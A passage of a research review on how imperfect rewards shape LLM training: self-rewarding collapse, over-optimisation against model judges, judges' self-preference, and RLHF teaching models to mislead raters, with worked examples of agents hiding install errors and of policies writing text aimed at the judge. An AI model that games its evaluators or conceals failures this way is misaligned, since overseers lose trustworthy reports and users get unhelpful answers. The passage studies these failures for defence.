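He and colleagues explain both the rise and the fall as sharpening, in which training makes the model's already likely answers more likely. Under the RLHF objective, with its KL penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β at 1, an answer that the model gives half the time would rise to 73% after one full round, 88% after two and 95% after three. Real updates move the model only part of the way to the best policy. He and colleagues prove that, if the majority answer never changes and every update makes it more likely, the policy ends up giving that answer every time. Training then helps on problems where the first majority was right and reinforces the error where it was wrong.

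In one experiment, a model was trained on 25 problems, one at a time, and rewarded for its confidence in its own answers. In 22 cases, it only became surer of the answer it already preferred, whether right or wrong. In the other three, its preferred answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

Sharpening explains what happens on one problem in isolation, but not why models improve on problems they never trained on. He and colleagues also saw this improvement when they trained a model on single problems whose best-rewarded answers were mostly wrong. The model still began to solve two other problems it had previously failed.

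*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, October 2026) offers an explanation based on the whole batch of problems used in each update. All the problems in a batch change the same parameters, and at ordinary batch sizes, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. A wrong label therefore does little damage to the model's answer to its own problem. The harm depends on whether the wrong labels in a batch all push the model in the same direction.

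Errors that have nothing in common partly cancel. In a batch four times as large, the useful part of the update, which is shared across problems, grows about fourfold, while unrelated errors only double. The ratio of error to signal therefore halves. Let ε be the share of problems with wrong labels, *s*ₑ the typical size of the sideways push from a wrong label, and *s*₉ the typical size of the correct update for one problem. Let ρₑ and ρ₉ measure how closely those pushes and updates line up from one problem to another. As the batch grows, the misdirected part of the update, as a fraction of the correct part, approaches

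ε × (*s*ₑ/*s*₉) × √(ρₑ/ρ₉).

If the errors are uncorrelated, ρₑ is zero and the misdirection disappears, however many labels are wrong. Misdirection from correlated errors remains at any batch size.

Random mistakes are the simplest case. Suppose each true reward *r*, either 0 or 1, has a probability ε of being flipped. The expected reward is then (1 − ε)*r* + ε(1 − *r*) = ε + (1 − 2ε)*r*. The constant ε drops out because updates depend on how an attempt compares with the average, so the average update is the correct one multiplied by 1 − 2ε. If 30% of rewards are flipped, the average update is 40% of its normal size but points the same way.

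Wilson and colleagues checked these predictions by measuring the cosine of the angle between updates from different rewards on the same answers. The cosine is 1 when two updates point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and negative when they oppose each other. Across five models, the estimated cosine between the majority-vote update and the correct one was 1, within the margin of error. In the first training batch for one model, the majority answer was wrong on 76 of 256 problems, yet the majority-vote update raised the expected true reward on 82% of those 76.

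The kind of error mattered far more than the number of errors. Flipping about 20% of labels at random left the update's direction intact. Flipping the same share by a rule, so that the longest correct answers lost their reward and the shortest wrong ones gained it, cut the cosine to 0.287. At 31%, the cosine was −0.129, so the update on balance pushed the model the wrong way. Self-certainty, which favours one kind of answer on every problem, had a cosine of 0.902 in the same comparison.

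This is the best available account of the early gains, but it covers only the start of training. Wilson and colleagues trained one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, for about 20 steps, while the collapses described above mostly took hundreds. Even in that short run, training with correct answers worked better than majority-vote training. It raised the accuracy of the model's majority answer over 64 attempts from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for majority-vote training. The errors also accumulated slightly faster from step to step than unrelated errors would. The account is compatible with the later collapse, since a model that answers "0" to everything makes the same error on every problem, and a large batch cannot cancel an error that is always the same.

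### What separates improvement from collapse

The model's starting knowledge matters most. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that majority voting brought lasting improvement only to a Qwen model with extra training in mathematics. A general-purpose Qwen model improved on science questions but collapsed after 500 steps, and Llama models failed entirely. Rewarding self-certainty led to collapse in every setting they tried. Zhao and colleagues had reported gains from it on Llama and other model families, so the difference probably reflects the length of training as well as the model.

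Rahman and colleagues traced Llama's failure to its reasoning. The model often reached correct answers through steps that did not support them, which suggested memorisation. They then trained a small Llama model on worked reasoning for 43,500 mathematics problems before training it with majority votes, and it improved. Training on only the final solutions to the same problems did not help as much. The gains were largest when the model had also read another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. However, Wilson and colleagues note that Qwen models can improve even under rewards unrelated to correctness, which is a reason for caution about the many successes with these models.

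Collapse also depends on the number and difficulty of the training problems. When He et al. gave a model the same number of updates on sets of different sizes, training was stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. On a small set, the model soon gives the same answer to each problem every time, so the reward stops changing the model. Training can be stable even when the answers are wrong. When the researchers chose 32 problems whose majority answers were mostly wrong, the model settled on wrong answers to all of them, though it still improved on other tests. Shafayat et al. delayed collapse on a larger set by training only on the third of the problems where the model's attempts agreed most. They also found that correct answers to 1% of the problems were enough to show when to stop training.

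How much the reward depends on the policy's own confidence also matters. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, corrupted rewards on an arithmetic task in controlled ways. For the same total amount of error, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones. Self-scoring drifts towards rewarding wrong answers, because a confident mistake earns a high score, becomes more common and then earns a higher one. Using several different models to produce the labels weakened this loop. The resulting system did 6.2% better than the best method that relied on a single model's own scores, and came within 3.6% of training on correct answers. Having a model judge the finished answer in a separate step also made the reward depend less on confidence, though the effect was smaller for wrong answers.

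Most requests for help lack the features that make self-scoring work. Majority voting needs final answers that a program can compare, which advice and written reports seldom have. Even when answers can be compared, the model's attempts may well share the same error. If an assistant tends to say that a failed flight booking is fixed, that claim wins the vote among its own attempts, and a confidence reward favours it as long as the model writes it with high confidence. Adding more bookings to the batch would reinforce the error instead of cancelling it, because the same false claim recurs for every failed booking.

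## When a model judge accepts answers that are wrong or unhelpful

When a judge reads and scores each answer, the agent can no longer use the easiest exploit, which is to inflate its own grade. But every judge accepts some wrong or unhelpful answers, and training rewards those as much as good ones.

### How training finds a judge's mistakes

A policy doesn't need to know anything about its judge to exploit the judge's mistakes, because each update simply favours the kinds of output that score above the current average. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that a widely used training method behaves much like natural selection, with reward in the role of fitness. Roughly, a kind of output that makes up a share *p* of the total grows or shrinks at a rate proportional to

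*p* × (its average reward − the average reward of all outputs).

Suppose a policy produces three kinds of answer:

| Kind of answer | Share at the start | How often the judge accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 90% |
| Ordinary mistakes | 45% | 10% |
| One mistake that the judge never notices | 5% | 100% |

The average reward is 0.545. Correct answers and the unnoticed mistake both score above it, so both become more common while ordinary mistakes become rarer, and accuracy rises. When the ordinary mistakes have almost gone, perhaps 85% of answers are correct and 15% contain the unnoticed mistake. The average reward is now about 0.915. Correct answers receive only 0.9, so training now makes them rarer. Testing the judge before training would have given little warning of this, because the judge accepted 90% of correct answers and only 19% of wrong ones.

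Random errors, by contrast, mostly just slow down learning. Rad and colleagues prove that, in their simplified model, the policy still learns as long as the judge accepts a larger share of correct answers than of wrong ones. If it accepts a smaller share, accuracy falls to zero. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a programming model's best score fell only from 0.892 to 0.869 when the rates of randomly accepting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones both rose from 5% to 30%.

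Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, instead planted systematic errors in a program that checked two small models' arithmetic. The effect depended on the behaviour that each error encouraged. When the program accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models learned to begin with that word. They still did most of the sums correctly but stopped improving early. When the word was "python", they learned to write imitation program code followed by an invented result, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

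When the program accepted near misses both above and below the true answer, the models' performance levelled off. Accepting near misses on only one side did more damage, even though it produced fewer wrongful acceptances at first, probably because it pushed the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate. Wrongful rejections were much less harmful. When the program rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then got better at arithmetic.

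### The over-optimisation curve

Before model judges became common, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how far a policy can be optimized against an imperfect judge before it gets worse (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, 2022). Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its score, the gold reward, as ground truth. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its choices between pairs of answers and used them as proxies.

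The researchers optimised against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-*n* sampling, in which the policy writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favourite. They measured the distance *d* that each method had moved from the starting policy as the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-*n*, that divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The gold reward *R* followed these curves:

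- best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(*a* − *b* *d*)
- reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*)

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the method and the proxy. In both cases, the gold reward rises, peaks and then falls, while the proxy's score keeps rising. For best-of-*n*, the peak is at *d* = *a*/(2*b*). If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.25, the gold reward peaks at 1 when *d* is 2, which takes about 150 answers per question. When *d* reaches 4, the gold reward is back to its starting value of 0.

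Larger proxies and more training data raised the peak gold reward, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A KL penalty did not improve the gold reward at a given distance from the starting policy. It worked like stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold reward. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline caused by overoptimization and may have made it worse.

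The 2022 work left open how the safe distance depends on the amount of human data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit from a model in which the true quality of answers follows a bell curve. With *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K*, the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

√(min(log *M*, *K*)).

Moving further from the starting policy stops helping once *K* exceeds about log *M*. More data helps only slowly, since going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million doubles log *M* and raises the limit on improvement by about 41%. The formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, but those experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model's scores as the measure of true quality. A rise in those scores shows real improvement only if that model has no exploitable mistakes of its own.

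### A judge that passes 94% when 20% are correct

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, avoided that uncertainty by using school mathematics problems, whose answers a program can check. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, wrote four answers to each of 128 problems and then judged them without seeing the correct solutions. Zhou used DPO to train the model on pairs of one accepted and one rejected answer. After two rounds of this self-play, Zhou tested the model on 1,319 new problems and compared its final answers with the correct ones. Neither the judge nor the training process had access to the results of this comparison. To keep accuracy low, Zhou made the model use a terse format when answering, which suppressed its reasoning.

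The judge's pass rate, the share of all answers that it accepts, has two parts. It accepts correct answers at the true-positive rate and wrong ones at the false-positive rate, so

pass rate = accuracy × true-positive rate + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate.

Before self-play, accuracy was 0.209, the true-positive rate about 0.964 and the false-positive rate 0.651. The pass rate was therefore

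0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.201 + 0.515 = 0.716.

Wrong answers already made up most of what the judge accepted. After self-play, the judge passed 94% of answers on average over three runs, while accuracy was 20%. In the run with the smallest effect, the share of wrong answers it accepted had risen to 90.6%, only about 6 percentage points below the share of correct answers it accepted, so the judge barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones.

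The number of wrong answers had barely changed, but they had become more convincing. The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were shorter on average and neatly laid out, with faulty arithmetic. When Zhou kept the same method and data but rewarded correct answers instead of ones the judge accepted, the gap between pass rate and accuracy hardly moved, and accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points. The judge's verdicts therefore caused the inflation. A similar effect can appear when the model writing the answers is simply more capable. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable judges, describes a judge that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17% from a stronger one.

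Subtracting accuracy from the pass rate gives the gap:

gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × (1 − true-positive rate).

The false-positive rate cannot exceed 1, so the gap cannot exceed 1 − accuracy and can be largest when accuracy is low. With an initial accuracy of 0.209, the ceiling was 0.791, and self-play produced a gap of 0.735. When the same model could reason before answering, it started at an accuracy of 0.836 on a related set of problems, so the ceiling was 0.164, and the gap was only 0.086. The judge still accepted 54% of the remaining wrong answers. The bound limits how many wrong answers the judge can accept overall, but it does not protect a person who receives one.

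When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, the pass rate inflated in three of five runs, rising by 16 to 21 percentage points, but stayed roughly level or fell slightly in the other two. Suppressing the policy's reasoning made the original gap between pass rate and accuracy unusually large. In a more natural test on programming problems, where a smaller Qwen model reasoned freely and had received no self-play training, the pass rate still exceeded accuracy by 27.5 percentage points.

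### Why a panel of judges shares the blind spot

A natural precaution is to use a judge from a different company, or several judges that must all agree. Zhou gave the trained model's wrong answers to judges that had played no part in its training, and compared the results with those from before self-play:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
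| Llama-3.1-8B, from Meta | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B, from Google | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B, a larger relative | 57% | 77% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all agreeing | 44% | 55% |

The table shows the run with the smallest effect. Over three runs, the panel accepted an average of 65% of wrong answers after self-play.

Requiring agreement helps most when judges make unrelated mistakes, but these judges all respond to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose half of the wrong answers look convincing, and each of three judges accepts 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Each judge then accepts 50% of wrong answers. If their mistakes were unrelated, all three would accept only 0.5³, or 12.5%. Instead, all three accept 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³, or about 36.5%. If training then makes every wrong answer convincing, the panel accepts about 73%. Zhou proves a general version of this result. When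 judges depend on one shared sign of quality, no voting rule will reliably reject the most convincing mistakes if an extra vote in favour can never hurt an answer.

Training directly against the panel did not change accuracy, but it raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%.

### Making the judge answer first

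Telling the judge to work out the problem for itself, and to reject the answer if unsure, still left the false-positive rate at 0.719. The judge could see the candidate answer while it worked, and its calculations tended to agree with that answer.

Zhou then required the judge to write its own final answer before comparing the two, and accepted the candidate only if they matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could still see the candidate. Under this rule, a wrong answer is accepted only if the judge independently makes the same mistake. The false-positive rate therefore cannot exceed the judge's error rate, which was 7% on these problems, and is usually lower because two wrong answers often differ. When the judge didn't see the candidate, it still accepted 97% of correct answers and only about 1% of wrong ones.

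The method also prevented inflation when used as a training reward. In three runs of self-play, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. But the policy's accuracy in mathematics stayed essentially flat.

These conditions were favourable because the judge could solve 93% of the problems, while the policy, with its reasoning suppressed, could solve only about 21%. On harder programming tasks, answering first helped the larger judges but hurt the smallest, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. When that judge chose the best of 16 programs, the gap between its verdicts and the real test results grew from 0.588 to 0.637.

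*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) found the same limit with much stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote batches of short programs, and visible tests together with a score from Claude Opus 4.8 determined which ones to develop further. On a task of merging overlapping number ranges, 90 of 96 programs in one run and 93 of 96 in another scored highly but failed hidden tests. The judge cited the faulty line as a reason for full marks. When the judge had to commit to its own solution first, such failures disappeared in both runs.

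On another task, reading lengths of time from text, the judge's own solution was wrong. When the judge answered first, the number of programs it misjudged rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. In one of those runs, the final programs were exactly as accurate as the judge's faulty solution, yet the score was 0.99. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was a better judge of the range-merging task. It solved the task in all three attempts, compared with one in three for Opus, and misjudged only 4 of 96 programs even without answering first.

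Gozel's experiment covered just four tasks, two of which showed no effect, but it suggests that developers can take an easy precaution by asking a judge to solve the task several times, and checking its solutions, before relying on it. Few seem to have adopted the method. Of the 24 default judge set-ups that Gozel examined in widely used evaluation software, none made the judge commit to an answer first, and nine used the weaker instruction to work through the problem with the candidate answer in view.

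### Help without a single right answer

Most requests for help have no such definite answer for a judge to commit to. Two good advisers would write different letters telling an employer about an illness. A judge that accepted only letters matching its own would reject nearly all the good ones, but if it accepted any letter of similar quality, it would again be scoring how convincing the letter looks. Gozel excluded three other set-ups from the count because they involved subjective tasks, where committing to an answer has no clear meaning.

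A judge can check parts of a reply by working out the answer before reading it. For example, it could work out a safe dose of medicine or the deadline for an appeal, then compare its answer with the advice. This works only when the answer follows from information the judge already has, so it would not expose a false claim about a flight booking.

For open-ended work, Zhou suggests the judge might commit to a rubric or a runnable test instead, but leaves the idea to future research. A rubric written in advance stops the judge from adjusting its standards to suit the answer, but a convincing answer can still influence how the judge applies them.

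### Judges that reason before they score

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested both rubrics and more careful judging on open-ended requests. Their gold-standard judge, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 models learned to predict those scores. Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first, which they learned by imitating the gold-standard judge's written reasoning. The researchers then trained three small policies against each kind of judge for up to 1,200 steps and used the gold-standard judge to score the policies' answers to 1,000 new requests.

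Before policy training began, judges with and without reasoning both looked reliable, but they had very different effects on training. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the gold standard, the largest judge without reasoning scored 87.8, and a smaller one with reasoning scored 89.3. Policies trained with the non-reasoning judges eventually earned close to the maximum reward from those judges, while their gold-standard scores rose and then fell, as in the earlier over-optimisation work. Larger judges only delayed the fall, and a KL penalty did not prevent it either. The researchers also gave the largest non-reasoning judge a rubric for each request, written by the gold-standard judge without seeing any answers. This raised the judge's agreement score to 89.7, but the gold-standard scores of policies trained with it still fell.

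Gold-standard scores, the usual measure of success, kept rising with the reasoning judges, slowly at first and then steeply after 700 to 1,000 steps. But the best-scoring policy, which began as Llama-3.1-8B, had stopped doing what users asked. The researchers read about 100 of its replies and found them consistently unhelpful, with text aimed at the judge instead of the user.

The same policy also did well with a judge that had no part in its training. On Arena-Hard-V2, a public test in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's replies with those of a baseline model, the policy won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini 2.5 scored 85% and OpenAI's o3 scored 92%. The policy scored 39% on the test's harder prompts, but a version trained by comparing pairs of answers scored 86% on those and 91% on creative writing. The researchers rewrote the gold-standard judge's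 instructions several times to counter the pattern, without success.

The reasoning judges had probably learned the gold-standard judge's weaknesses along with its way of reasoning, so a policy that learned to fool the small reasoning judge would also fool the large gold-standard judge. Policies trained with judges that had learned to reason without imitating the gold standard scored well only with the judge used in training, which supports this explanation.

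Only the Llama policy did this well on the public test. Both judges it misled date from 2025, so current models may resist this particular trick. The result still shows that approval from a stronger, independent judge is weak evidence that replies are helpful unless someone also reads them.

### Judges' preference for their own text

A model that is both policy and judge may also favour text that resembles its own. Evidence for this bias has grown, although some of it overstates the effect.

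Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models from four companies answer 620 questions that doctors had asked during their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told who had written them. To separate bias from quality, the researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 places. The bias appeared with and without a rubric. Telling the models who had written each answer reduced the bias slightly, so it didn't depend on their being told which answers were their own.

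Precise criteria don't remove the bias either. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used yes-or-no criteria that a program could also check, such as whether code passes a particular test. They divided the rate at which a judge passed its own failures by the rate at which it passed the failures of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no bias. On programming tasks, the ratio was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5's verdicts were 97% accurate overall, so its high ratio probably reflects a few errors, mostly on its own work. On a simpler test of following instructions, most ratios were only slightly above 1, and few differed from it significantly. In medical conversations, where many criteria are matters of opinion, the bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. A panel of judges from five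 model families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

A judge can appear to favour itself because the question is hard. If a model got a question wrong, it may be unable to recognise the right answer, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for this by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge chose the substitute just as often, self-preference could not be the reason. When they applied this check to four earlier studies, only about half of the results remained statistically significant, and uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured bias. The models in this test were older than those Ansari and colleagues used, and the newer medical study did not include the same check.

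Self-preference is therefore real in at least some models, but its size is uncertain. Even a small bias can matter in training, because it pushes every update in the same direction. A judge without this bias may still accept wrong answers to questions that are hard for it.

### Score inflation without training

A model can exploit its judge even without further training. In iterative refinement, the model writes a draft, a judge criticises and scores it, and the model uses that feedback to revise the draft for a higher score.

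In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) used one model to revise and judge 23 college application essays over five rounds. The judge scored grammar, depth, detail, style and overall quality. Three human readers with a background in the humanities rated each version on the same criteria, and no reader saw two versions from the same series of revisions. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores climbed well above the human ratings, which fell in the final round. Grammar was the only criterion on which the judge and the readers agreed that the essays kept improving.

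The inflation depended on what the judge had seen. A fresh copy of GPT-3.5 that read each essay on its own gave scores close to the human ratings. Scores also stayed close when the author and the judge saw different amounts of the earlier exchange. When both saw the same history, the scores diverged from the human ratings, and a longer shared history widened the gap. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads the author and the judge to misread the criteria in the same way. GPT-4 inflated its scores less, but they were still higher than the human ratings.

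Newer evidence suggests that stronger models and fresh judges don't fully solve the problem. Zhou had a small Qwen model write 16 programs for each problem, judge each one separately, and choose its favourite. When the model chose from 16 programs instead of one, the gap between the judge's pass rate and the real one grew from 0.20 to 0.588, while the share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%. Gozel's range-merging experiment produced a similar gap with recent Claude models, even though the author and the judge were different models.

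Judges can also disagree about whether refinement has helped. In *STRIVE* (2026), a test of how well models write and assess plausible answers, a GPT judge passed 28.3% of some models' single-attempt outputs and 74.8% of their refined ones. A Qwen judge reviewing outputs from the same models passed 51.7% before refinement and 48.7% afterwards. Checking a judge against human labels helps only if the sample is representative. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), which studied agents that revise their own instructions, describes a judge that agreed with people on 80% of the cases used to tune it but on only 51.9% of the full set. In one of the paper's self-revision loops, a change with no real content raised the agent's score.

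## When people approve of answers that did not help them

Unlike a model judge, a user has a stake in the answer, but their rating reflects only what they believe and feel when they give it. An answer can therefore earn approval without helping, either by pleasing the user, for instance by agreeing with them or praising their work, or by hiding what went wrong. Suppose someone asks an assistant to check a business plan that underestimates the rent. The assistant might call the plan excellent, or it might fail to open the spreadsheet but still report that the figures add up. Either answer may get a good rating, even though neither corrects the rent.

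Someone who missed a failure in an answer would probably rate the answer lower if they had more information. More information has less effect on the ratings of someone who prefers to hear that they are right.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what RLHF teaches an agent when the rater sees only some of what the agent does. The rater forms a belief about what happened and tends to prefer whichever attempt seems more valuable under that belief. Training therefore raises the rater's estimate of the value of the agent's work.

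In one example, an agent installs software and the rater reads only the log. The agent earns 1 point for installing a graphics driver. It can then try to install a second package, CUDA, and gains another 10 points if this works or loses 5 if it fails. It can also keep error messages out of the log. The agent loses 1 more point for a hidden failure than for a visible one, because the user dislikes concealment.

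Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. If a log mentions only the driver, the agent may have stopped there, for a total of 1, or it may have hidden a failure, for a total of 1 − 5 − 1 = −5. A rater who thinks these are equally likely values the log at −2. A visible failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4, so hiding it raises the rater's estimate by 2 points.

| What the agent does | True value | Apparent value |
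|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3.0 | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5 |

RLHF selects the agent that hides errors, although honest logging is better for the user. If *q* is the probability the rater assigns to an ambiguous log concealing a failure, the rater values that log at 1 − 6*q*. RLHF stops favoring the agent that hides errors only when this value falls below −4, which requires *q* to exceed 5/6, or about 83%.

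A suspicious rater can also lead training to favor a worse action. Suppose CUDA works only 10% of the time and the rater is 90% sure that an ambiguous log hides a failure. Stopping after installing the driver is then the best choice, with a true value of 1, but the rater values it at −4.4. The rater values trying CUDA with full logging at −2.5, so training selects that instead. The agent then attempts an installation that will probably fail, just to show that it isn't hiding anything.

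Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. The overestimation error is the average amount by which the rater overvalues the agent's attempts, and the underestimation error is the average amount by which the rater undervalues them. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its overestimation error and apparent value are both higher than those of the truly best policy. It shows overjustification if its underestimation error and true value are both lower than those of the truly best policy.

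They prove that when RLHF prefers a worse policy to the truly best one, at least one of these failures must occur. The reason is that

apparent value = true value + overestimation error − underestimation error.

The policy that RLHF selects has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best policy. Its overestimation error minus its underestimation error must therefore be larger than the best policy's, so its overestimation must be higher or its underestimation lower. The proof, which also covers DPO, assumes unlimited feedback and a log that depends only on what happened.

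In the theory, even a careful rater can misjudge the agent's work. A rater who knew exactly how often this agent hid failures would value its work correctly on average, but real raters don't know that. In a small simulation, telling the learning algorithm what the rater believes produced the best policy in three of four cases. In the fourth, which used the numbers in the table, the agent still hid errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so the algorithm cannot learn from the ratings which the user would prefer.

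### An experiment with human evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder for people to detect. They trained two language models, both now old, with 7 billion parameters each. One answered questions about long stories by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote short programs.

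The experiments with story questions used two reward models. One was trained on votes from a public chatbot leaderboard, and the other on people's assessments of arguments in this kind of task. In the programming experiments, a program earned the reward by passing the two easiest of its tests, which imitated the check a hurried reviewer might make.

Thirty-five people with experience in reading and question-answering then judged the story answers and had three minutes for each. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run the code and write their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, and they didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

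| Task and reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False-positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, leaderboard votes | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific ratings | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. The false-positive rates before and after training are comparable because they cover only questions that the model got wrong both times. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

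After training, the story model supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Wrong programs became harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so they hadn't become lazier. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often.

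Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since challenged the story results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, they examined the original code and found that it cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, although the stories averaged about 5,000. They estimate that 86–88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question, so the policy usually couldn't learn to answer correctly. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right.

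Chandna and colleagues repeated the leaderboard-vote experiment with full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, along with the reward. When they kept the new model but shortened the stories again and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance but still did not fall as the reward rose. The original result therefore also depended on the model or the prompting.

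The original team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They argued that many developers truncate text to save computing power, and that withholding the story simulates the situation of people who have no time to check a long document.

That defence is reasonable for some kinds of work, but it narrows the claim. The story experiment shows that training can make answers more persuasive when neither the policy nor its judge can find the truth. It doesn't show that RLHF favours persuasion when the policy could get more reward by being right. The programming result has held up better. The code cut about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have made the programs denser, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The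 critics did not repeat the human evaluations for either task.

### How much raters reward agreement

Unlike the evaluators in that experiment, users often have a personal interest in a particular answer, because they already have opinions and want to hear that they are right. There was modest early evidence that human ratings encourage sycophancy, which is agreement or praise that the facts don't justify.

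Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had used to train assistants. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, but no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that endorsed a misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction higher when it came with an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the false answer above the explained correction 45% of the time.

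*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates agreement that the user deserves from agreement that they don't. In all three collections of human ratings it examined, people preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one. The difference between the two shares of comparisons was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a set of ratings from five countries.

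Much of this preference for agreement appeared where the user was right. Where the user's claim was false, the result depended on who was rating. Raters on Chatbot Arena favoured agreement with false moral or interpersonal claims by 23.4 points, while raters in Community Alignment disfavoured it by 2.3 points. The explanation that people want flattery and models learn to supply it is therefore too simple.

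A small preference can still matter, because training amplifies it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives this effect from the RLHF objective. In the simplest case, every reply that agrees with a false belief scores *g* points more than every reply that corrects it. Training with a KL penalty of strength β then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(*g*/β).

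With *g* at 0.5 and β at 1, training would raise a model's rate of agreement with a false belief from 30% to 41%. A rate of 1% would rise to only 1.6%, so a model that is sure of the facts has some protection. If *g* is negative, the same training makes the model less sycophantic.

Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing replies and 64 correcting ones for each of many questions in which the user expressed a mistaken belief. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger sample increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others. A developer who looked only at the average across all questions could miss a large group on which training was making the model more sycophantic.

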